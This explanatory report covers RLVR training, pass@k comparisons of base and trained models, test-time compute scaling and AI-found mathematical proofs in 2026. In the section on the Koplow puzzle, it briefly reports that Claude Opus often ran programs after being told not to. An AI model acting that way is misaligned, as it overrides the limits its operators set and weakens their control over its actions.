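A language model can't play a theorem against itself, but for many problems a program can check the final answer. RLVR uses such checks to train the model, with the aim of making this average as large as possible:

J(θ) = average of r(x, y), over problems x and the model's attempts y

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, and the reward r is 1 if the attempt's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training requires only problems and a way to check answers, so the model has no human solutions to copy. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a base model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, from about 16% to 71%.

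A common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of separate attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one its reward. The training procedure then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The procedure adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a correct attempt has a larger effect when successes are rarer.

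The procedure also limits how much it can learn from one batch of attempts. As Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, set out, it maximises the average of this quantity over all the tokens in the group:

the smaller of [ratio × advantage] and [limited ratio × advantage]

The ratio is the token's probability under the adjusted weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The limited ratio is the same number kept within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token from a correct attempt has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no gain until the model has produced new attempts. Without this limit, one lucky answer could change the model drastically.

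RLVR resembles a simpler version of AlphaZero's loop. Making several attempts and checking them is a crude search that gives better results than a single attempt, and training moves the model towards those results. But AlphaZero's search compares the alternatives at every move, while RLVR usually only marks a whole attempt right or wrong, and an attempt may run to thousands of tokens. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour as well.

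Over many attempts, useful steps can still stand out. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this mathematically in a simplified model, where reasoning means choosing one of several known operations at each step. What matters is a ratio:

task-advantage ratio = chance of success if the model chooses the operation ÷ chance of success if it doesn't

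Training makes an operation more common if it leads to correct answers more often than the alternatives do, and less common if it does so less often. Suppose setting up an equation leads to a correct answer 6% of the time and other first steps do so 3% of the time. The model will then learn to set up equations more often. But a weaker model might make so many algebra mistakes that equations succeed only 1% of the time, while guessing from the wording succeeds 2% of the time. Training would then steer that model away from the right method. Barzilai and colleagues prove that if correct steps have a clear enough advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the solution's length. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long or end with the wrong method.

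### Problems too hard to learn from

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and standard deviation. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation plus a tiny number that prevents division by zero, so every advantage is also 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need a new approach.

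Problems that the model always solves have no effect either, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 12,000 mathematics problems. After 50 training steps, the model was always correct on more than half of the problems. This share later settled at about three quarters, which left only about 3,000 problems useful for training.

How often a hard problem provides a training signal depends on p, the model's chance of solving it in one attempt. A group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. If p is one in a thousand, about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success. If p is one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success, and the training run will probably end before the model learns anything from that problem.

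Training on other problems can still help indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Getting better at algebra on easy problems may raise its chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred. It can then solve the hard problem often enough to learn from it directly. RLVR can extend a model's ability in this way, but only if problems of intermediate difficulty lead up to the hard ones.

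### Does the base model win with enough attempts?

The average score of a trained model doesn't show whether it has learned to solve new problems or now solves more consistently the ones it could already solve occasionally. Researchers use *pass@k* to separate the two. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p in each independent attempt:

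pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical base model solves each problem in a test on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves 70% of the problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 30%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer and can't check it. But training has removed its ability to solve 30% of the problems, and the base model solves more problems when both models get at least 24 attempts.

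Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

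The gap between the base and trained models in the range of problems they could solve grew during training. In one run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own most typical ones, though they tested this on only two contest problems.

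Six versions of the training method gave similar results. All the trained models scored more than 40 percentage points below what the base model achieved with 256 attempts, so the training was far from perfect even at making existing ability reliable.

*Distillation*, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. The small model was therefore capable of better reasoning than RLVR alone had produced. But distillation doesn't explain how the stronger model gained its ability. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with RLVR, starting from a much larger base model.

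### When is a rare ability a new one?

Giving a base model many attempts can make it look more capable than it is. Every answer in the AIME contest is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at each problem would include the right answer for about 63% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the contest problems that were hardest for it. Five of the six clear cases included at least one valid solution. Luck can't explain the whole result, because the base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

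Solution length is a more serious complication. A base model gives some probability to every possible text, including a proof of any provable theorem, so it could solve everything with unlimited attempts, and what matters is how many it would need. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raised the chance at each step to 95%, the model would succeed 36% of the time. In practice, the trained model solves a problem that the base model never would, even if one could describe the training as sharpening an ability that was already there. A thousand attempts can show what a base model can do on school-style contest problems, because their solutions are short, but no feasible number would be enough for a proof with hundreds of steps.

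Both sides of the dispute also compare trained models with their base models rather than with people. A base model trained on the whole literature might occasionally produce an idea that would not have occurred to any human expert, among thousands of worthless ones. If a checker can recognise the good idea, training can make ideas of that kind common. The trained model could then reason better than people even if RLVR only sharpened what the base model could already do. It is unknown whether base models can produce such ideas, and comparing them with their trained versions can't settle the question.

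### Longer training, more attempts and a few worked solutions

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models hadn't trained for long enough. Long runs tend to fail because the model settles too early on a few ways of answering. Its attempts at a problem become nearly identical, so they either all succeed or all fail, and the training signal disappears. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the company kept a small model improving for longer. The company penalized the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, and replaced that copy with a more recent one whenever progress stopped. The training set had about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles.

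The model started from one that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 in logic puzzles. These gains alone don't refute Yue and colleagues, because the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the company's research on prolonged training, called ProRL, also found that the model could solve a wider range of problems. The large gain in logic puzzles makes this more plausible, since a base model has probably had less practice with invented puzzles than with school mathematics.

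After thousands of steps, longer training also brought smaller gains and sometimes reduced performance. NVIDIA then increased the number of attempts per problem. This could help because, by the formula for groups, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success in a group of 500, compared with 1.6% in a group of 16. The larger group requires the model to write about 30 times as much per problem.

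Cai and colleagues helped models with hard problems instead of waiting for a lucky success. They first had each model attempt every training problem 256 times, to find the ones it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A stronger model supplied worked solutions to about 20 of these. The model trained on the solutions, then went through ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated the whole cycle three times.

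The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by half a percentage point, in line with Yue and colleagues' results. The new method raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the base version failed all 256 attempts at a problem. The versions trained with the new method solved the problem in 226 of those cases, but failed in 38 cases where the base version had succeeded.

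The test conditions make the gains harder to interpret. One of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for the same model on the same contest. The model probably had too little room to write out its reasoning, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to answer more briefly. The worked solutions also came from a stronger model, so the experiment shows how a model can catch up with a stronger one but not how the best model could improve further.

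### Can models learn to combine skills?

Many new ideas are new combinations of old ones, so some researchers test whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills that it has only used separately. They need to know exactly what the model has seen, which is impossible with ordinary mathematics because nobody can search trillions of training tokens for every similar problem.

Invented tasks avoid this. In a widely copied design from 2025, Yuan and colleagues taught a model functions that change strings of letters. One might reverse a word, and another might repeat its last letter. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the design, the questions give only the functions' names, so the model has to remember what each one does and apply them in the right order. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses 21 functions, which can form 194,481 chains of four, too many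 to learn one by one. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply one function to the result of another when it already knew both.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less encouraging result for chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chains of three to five parts if the model had already seen worked examples with two. It produced no improvement when the model had seen only single problems, even though the model could do every part. A likely explanation is that this model hardly ever completed a chain, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

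The separate skills matter as well. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of fictional people and asked questions that required one fact from the model's memory and another from a text in front of it, such as the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. A model trained directly on worked answers to such questions got 90% right when the chain of relationships was familiar, but only 18% when the chain included a kind of relationship absent from the training questions. It had apparently memorised patterns of questions instead of learning a general method.

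A second model first practised recalling facts and reading texts separately. It initially combined the two skills poorly, scoring 35% on familiar chains and 24% on chains with new relationships. Reinforcement learning on questions that required both skills then improved it greatly, and it did much better than the first model on chains with new relationships. The first model gained almost nothing from the same training. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new combinations of skills, but only after the model has mastered the individual skills.

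Models that have mastered single operations still need practice in combining them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, had models insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Models that practised single operations improved little at sequences, but those that practised sequences also became good at single operations. The difference was greatest when a task split into branches and later combined their results. On these tasks, models that had practised only single operations did those almost perfectly, but their success rate on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero.

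Small errors explain part of this. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time gets all 30 operations in a sequence right only 21% of the time. A mistake also produces a list that wouldn't have appeared in single-step practice, which makes the next mistake more likely.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished between making longer chains and finding new kinds of solution. They used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 4, 3, 2 and 2 to make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters solved about 70% of puzzles with five numbers and over 40% of those with six, given 32 attempts per puzzle.

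The researchers also removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, along with all longer versions of it. The model they tested learned to use this form anyway. Its base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for a puzzle they solved, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning had taught the model when a pattern was useful without rewarding that pattern directly.

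Some forms remained difficult. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left to right has to choose the first division before it has worked out what goes in the brackets. When the smallest model used four-number solutions of this shape, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for solutions that divided one pair of numbers by another. The gap was smaller for the largest model, at 80% and 91%. Planning ahead for a complicated later step may be harder to learn than carrying out more steps.

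Developers can apply these findings to ordinary training problems. Xu and colleagues joined pairs of mathematics problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. For example, the second problem might use a number that is 6 less than the first answer. This turned easy problems, which no longer gave a training signal, into harder ones that did, without anyone having to write new solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 23% on its first attempts at AIME 2024 after ordinary RLVR and 31% after training on the joined problems. It scored 38% when the researchers began with single problems and gradually increased the chains to three.

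Together, the studies suggest that RLVR can produce abilities that the examples didn't demonstrate if the model knows the parts, practises on combined problems, and succeeds at some of them early. None of the experiments required the model to invent a part. The string functions, relationships and rules of arithmetic all came from the researchers or from human text.

### What small models show about large ones

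Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, whereas leading models have a trillion or more. With this training method, a model of any size learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. But a larger base model solves more problems at least occasionally. A small model's failure to combine two skills may therefore be weak evidence of how training would affect a larger model that already combines them one time in fifty.

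There is some evidence that larger models benefit more. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, joining problems raised the average score across several tests by 3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for one with 30 billion. But the gain for the largest model may be exaggerated, because ordinary RLVR had worked unusually badly on it, leaving it with a lower score than a model half its size.

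The amount of training differs even more than model size. NVIDIA's long run took about 16,000 hours of chip time, which would cost around $40,000 at $2.50 an hour, a tiny fraction of what leading developers spend on a system. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually enable a model to surpass its base model. Their findings are good evidence about the methods and budgets of early 2025, but weak evidence about what RLVR can achieve at its present scale.

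Small experiments are still the best way to find out why training works, since researchers can control everything the model has seen and repeat a run with one thing changed. At the largest scale, they have to judge from results. An AI-written proof of an open problem can't be a copy of a human solution. But to know how much the training added, researchers would also need to know how often the base model would have found the proof, and nobody could run enough attempts to measure that for a proof with thousands of steps.

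## How much does more thinking time improve reasoning?

Giving a model more time to think usually improves its answers, but each further gain tends to require several times as much thinking time as the one before. Extra time helps most when there is a way to tell good answers or steps from bad ones. It stops helping when the model has no new approaches to try.

### Ways to use the extra time

The simplest way to give a model more thinking time is to let it write more before it answers. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a child who knows long multiplication can do it on paper. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) proves that teaching a network to write the product straight away takes a number of training steps that grows exponentially with the number of digits. A network can learn the task when the training examples include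 the intermediate steps. A model that writes at length can also try an approach, notice that it fails and start again.

A system can also make many independent attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, 100 attempts will include at least one correct answer 87% of the time. But someone still has to pick out a correct attempt, for example by running tests on a program or checking a proof in Lean.

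Without a checker, the system can choose the most common answer, but this fails if too many attempts share the same mistake. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into a hierarchy. A majority vote among three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra used three times the tokens but raised the average score by only 0.5 points. Using the official answer to pick the best of the three runs raised the average by 4.5 points, so some runs were better than the answer chosen by vote.

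In tree search, a model judges partial solutions instead of finished ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the method with the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes several first steps, such as 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. It then judges which positions could still lead to 24, and the software drops the others. From 6, 9 and 13, the search can continue with 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. When Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, it raised GPT-4's success rate on hard games from 4% to 74%.

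Judging partial solutions can greatly reduce the work of finding a complete one. If each step of a 20-step solution has three options, there are about 3.5 billion complete paths. A system that could recognise every wrong step immediately would have to examine at most 60 options.

A model can also criticise its own answer and revise it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit up to 999 answers to each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions raised the share of problems solved by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, but by 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the improvement, because a problem counted as solved if any submission was correct. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models sometimes reached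 a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### Small errors in long chains

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) calls these accumulating mistakes "snowball errors". In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used a similar calculation to argue that models that write one token at a time would never be reliable on long answers.

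The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. If a checker catches 99% of the wrong steps and the model redoes them correctly, only about one step in 10,000 remains wrong, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time. The model has to redo only about ten steps, which adds little computation beyond the checking. If the checker catches 90% of the wrong steps, the chain succeeds 37% of the time.

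### What does a hundredfold increase buy?

In OpenAI's published results for o1, its first reasoning model, a 100-fold increase in test-time compute (the compute a model uses to think before answering) raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Toby Ord found in 2025 that similar gains were common for other models and tests, although some levelled off below 80%. He expects the full curve to be S-shaped. If it is a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by four.

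| Test-time compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20% |
| 10 units | 50% |
| 100 units | 80% |
| 1,000 units | 94% |

If a model had a 20% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, eight attempts per problem would solve more than 80% of the problems. Progress on real tests is slower, probably in part because they mix easy and hard problems. A few more attempts are enough for the easy ones, but a problem that a model solves 1% of the time needs about 160 attempts to reach an 80% chance.

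Ord's main concern was that a developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but most of their improvement came from writing far more per answer, about 30 times as much in one example.

Developers could instead spend more on reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in test-time compute. Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord therefore expected further progress to depend more on thinking time, which in his view gives a model longer to solve a problem without making it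 more intelligent.

Whether longer thinking or more training is cheaper depends on how many questions people ask. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites research on board games in which 15 times as much test-time compute gave the same improvement as ten times as much training. Suppose this also held for a language model that cost $100 million to train and costs $1 per difficult question. Ten times as much training would cost another $900 million, and thinking 15 times as long another $14 per question. Longer thinking would then be cheaper for up to about 64 million questions, and far cheaper for a single famous open problem.

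### Measurements on newer models

Measurements by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute allow a rough check of Ord's figures, though the researchers didn't set out to test them. They gave models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than such tests usually allow. When a model filled its context, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. The table gives the average gain over the usual token budget.

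| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

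On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from about 30% to 42% with 78 times as many tokens, whereas Ord's pattern would have predicted about 85%. On FrontierMath, the score rose from about 51% to 63% with ten times as many tokens, whereas the pattern would have predicted about 80%. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gains on both tests varied widely between models.

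Models probably can't score as high on these tests as on a school mathematics contest, however long they think. A model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned, and some of the exam's official answers are wrong. On HealthBench, the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or the marking may have missed improvements. Ord's hundredfold rule seems to describe contest mathematics better than expert work in general.

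With the same limit on tokens, the newer models solved harder problems than the older models could, and usually solved them more consistently, so thinking for longer wasn't the only reason they improved. On four of the six tests, they also used fewer tokens per solved problem. This counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. But the newer models may use more computation per token, which the comparison doesn't measure.

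Newer models also make better use of one long attempt. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts, even though a problem counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. But on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are short, ten attempts solved more problems than one long attempt, 61% on average compared with 42%.

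In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop o1, says that models do better on almost any reasoning test when they think for longer. A long attempt can build on what the model has already found. But nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so developers have several agents work at once, even though this uses computation less efficiently.

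### Could search alone be enough?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that a system they call the Diligent Learner could explore longer and more varied lines of reasoning than any person can. It builds a solution step by step, and when a line of reasoning fails, it goes back to an earlier step and tries a different one.

One of their examples is a proof that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive whole numbers if no two of the numbers share a factor. The system might first check whether each side is odd or even. The right side is always even, but the left side is also even if a and b are both odd, so this doesn't produce a contradiction. The system then goes back and checks the remainders when each side is divided by 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2. The right side leaves 0, so the two sides can't be equal.

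Textbooks normally print only the successful argument, so a model that learns from them sees few examples of people getting stuck and going back. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a way to train models on both failed and successful branches, using tasks such as Sudoku.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the Diligent Learner works under two conditions. After any series of correct steps, its chance of proposing a useful next step must be at least a fixed minimum. And once it has followed a wrong path for long enough, it must be able to return to the last correct step. The proof also assumes a reliable checker for finished solutions.

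In the simplest case, the system recognises each wrong step immediately. To find a solution of T steps with at most a probability δ (delta) of failing, it then needs roughly this many tries:

tries = T × ln(T ÷ δ) ÷ γ

A system that can check each step needs about 9,200 tries in total to find a 100-step solution with a 1% risk of failure, if each try has a 10% chance of proposing the right next step. If it could check only finished solutions, each attempt would have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success.

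Even with a perfect checker, a search can become impractical if the chance of a useful step keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. For example, a chance that starts at 10% and halves every ten steps is only about one in ten billion after 300 steps.

### Testing the chance of a correct next step

*Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a puzzle to measure how this chance changes as a solution gets longer. A hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule is made up of terms, and each term is true when four particular positions in the row all contain a 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are true.

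The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to find the next term. It is given one of the term's four positions and has to choose the other three from 12 candidates, so a guess has a one-in-220 chance of being right. To do better, the model has to calculate and remove what the known terms contribute to each output. Once many terms are known, the rows are practically useless without this calculation.

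A small open model with 30 billion parameters became much less accurate at around 15 known terms and was close to guessing at 31, even though it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right nearly every time with 127 known terms if they could write and run programs. When Koplow and colleagues told them not to use programs, their success rate fell substantially as the number of terms grew, though Opus often ran programs anyway.

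Each of the larger models answered only about ten questions in each setting. Ten right answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even 74% is far more than the Diligent Learner requires. The small model clearly did not meet the first condition on this task.

Koplow and colleagues conclude that progress towards superintelligence depends less on deeper search than on models that can build and use tools. Their conclusion is convincing for tasks that require careful record-keeping. But every step of the puzzle was the same kind of task, and a short program can do it, so the results provide little evidence about steps that require a new idea.

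The puzzle also had a perfect checker, which open problems usually lack. Lean can check whether a step in a proof follows from the earlier ones, but not whether it leads towards the theorem. Koplow and colleagues point out that for rules like the one in their puzzle, working out whether a partial solution can still succeed normally takes more than exponential time. They avoided this by designing the puzzle so that each step had exactly one right answer, which they already knew.

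### Does the benefit level off?

Genewein and colleagues say that performance plateaus relatively quickly as test-time compute increases. Some measurements support this. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), the software prompted agents to continue whenever they tried to stop. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start.

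*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 84% of the easiest puzzles in a set but only 6% of the hardest, even though the tested models wrote several times as much about the hard ones. This is weaker evidence of a plateau, because harder puzzles lead to both longer answers and lower accuracy. The models might have done worse if they had written less.

Models often keep improving with longer runs. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 computer-security exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting weaknesses in a system. All ten models they compared were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the newer Claude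 Mythos Preview at a high one. When performance levels off therefore depends on the model and the task.

Whether a curve seems to level off also depends on the graph's scale. In Ord's pattern, going from 20% to 50% accuracy takes nine extra units of computation, going from 50% to 80% takes another 90, and going from 80% to 94% takes another 900. On a linear scale of total computation, this looks like a plateau. On a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the line rises fairly steadily until it gets close to 100%.

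OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Problems. In the interview with Brown, Patel estimates that a person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to do that much thinking. A single success can't show how performance grows with computation, and a tenth of the tokens might have been enough. Still, this one makes it unlikely that performance generally plateaus early, at least in mathematics.

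### The fast dog again

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would ever produce human insight. The conditions for the Diligent Learner help to explain when he would be right. Extra time can replace insight if the system has a realistic chance of finding every necessary step, and if something can recognise each one.

A proof might have 100 steps, 99 of which a model proposes half the time. The other step is an unusual idea that it proposes once in a trillion tries. With a checker for each step, the 99 ordinary steps take about 200 tries in total and the unusual one takes about a trillion. At 100 tokens per try, the search needs 100 trillion tokens, nearly 800 times as many as OpenAI's agents used. If the cost of running a model keeps falling fourfold a year, in about five years this search would cost what a run like OpenAI's costs today.

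If the chance of producing the unusual idea were instead one in 10²⁴, the search would need another trillion times as many tokens, more than any foreseeable computer could generate. Better training might raise the chance to one in a thousand, and finding the idea would then take seconds. A large enough improvement in reasoning can therefore make it practical to find ideas that a model would still miss after any realistic increase in speed.

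*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025) found only weak evidence that training a model to search within its own reasoning enabled it to solve new kinds of problems. McFadyen and colleagues later found that newer models solved harder problems, but their results compare different models, so they don't show that more time gave any one model new ideas.

Models often resubmit an answer they have been told is wrong instead of using their remaining tokens to try something else. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, models learned after each submission whether it was correct, and their instructions included an invitation to try a substantially different approach. The researchers ended a run when a model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Repeated answers ended 31% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and 46% on Humanity's Last Exam, while running out of tokens ended only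 0.3% and 4%, respectively.

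## Do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show better reasoning, or speed and knowledge?

AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026 through a combination of knowledge, speed and reasoning. The first solutions mostly combined obscure published results, which takes knowledge more than insight. By the autumn, the systems were solving problems that leading experts had worked on for years with access to the same literature, sometimes using approaches the experts had overlooked. This is the best evidence so far of an advantage in reasoning, though it covers only problems that people had already posed and whose solutions could be checked step by step.

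### Why mathematics is a good test

Other people can check every step of a proof, and a computer can do so if the proof is written in Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, point out that Fermat's Last Theorem is false if a, b and c can be zero, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A system that failed to exclude zero could produce a formally correct "disproof" of the true theorem. Even so, checking a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof.

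Mathematics also has an unusually good record of what people have tried. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a limit on how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls discussing an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. An AI system has now proved the conjecture. Specialists have often tried and failed for decades to prove a well-known conjecture, whereas nobody could tell whether other people with the same information and plenty of time would have failed with the chemist's molecule.

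Each advantage should leave different evidence. If a proof depends on a forgotten paper, or on a technique from a field that the specialists didn't know, the main advantage was knowledge. Speed or numbers are the likelier explanation if experts were already close to the answer, if the proof works through a huge number of routine cases, or if the system needed a huge number of attempts. The case for better reasoning is strongest when specialists knew the results and techniques used in the proof but had tried for years without finding the idea that worked, and the system found it with no more thinking than a person could do in a career.

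### Breadth and depth

In early 2026, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Patel in the interview *Terence Tao* that AI excelled at breadth and human experts at depth. His main evidence was a list of about 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about 50 of them within a few months, and then progress nearly stopped. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem, and none had led to another solution by AI alone.

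Almost all of the 50 problems had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. A typical solution combined one obscure technique with another published result. In systematic tests, a model solved any given problem only 1% or 2% of the time. At that rate, trying 1,000 problems would produce 10 to 20 successes, and the public would hear mainly about those.

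Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres into the air, higher than any person. In a mountain range, they soon reach the top of every low wall. But they can't jump part of the way up a higher wall, hold on to a ledge and start again from there, as mathematicians do when they build on partial progress. He said that in papers in top journals, existing methods usually handle about 80% of the problem, and the author has to invent a technique for the rest. He hadn't yet seen AI invent such a technique.

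On this account, the models had advantages in knowledge and in the number of copies that could be run. Patel thought these advantages could still be very powerful, because once models reach a certain level, copies of them can solve every problem at that level, and nobody can make a million copies of a human expert.

Other assessments from the spring were similar. In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that AI working alone could not yet settle deep conjectures. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found that some AI results were as good as those in professional journals, but none was a major breakthrough.

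### The summer of 2026

On 20 May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, so wide knowledge probably mattered a lot. People improved substantially on the result within weeks, which suggests they could easily follow the idea once they saw it.

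In July, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians verified the result by the next morning. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, so such results can come from extensive search as well as from insight.

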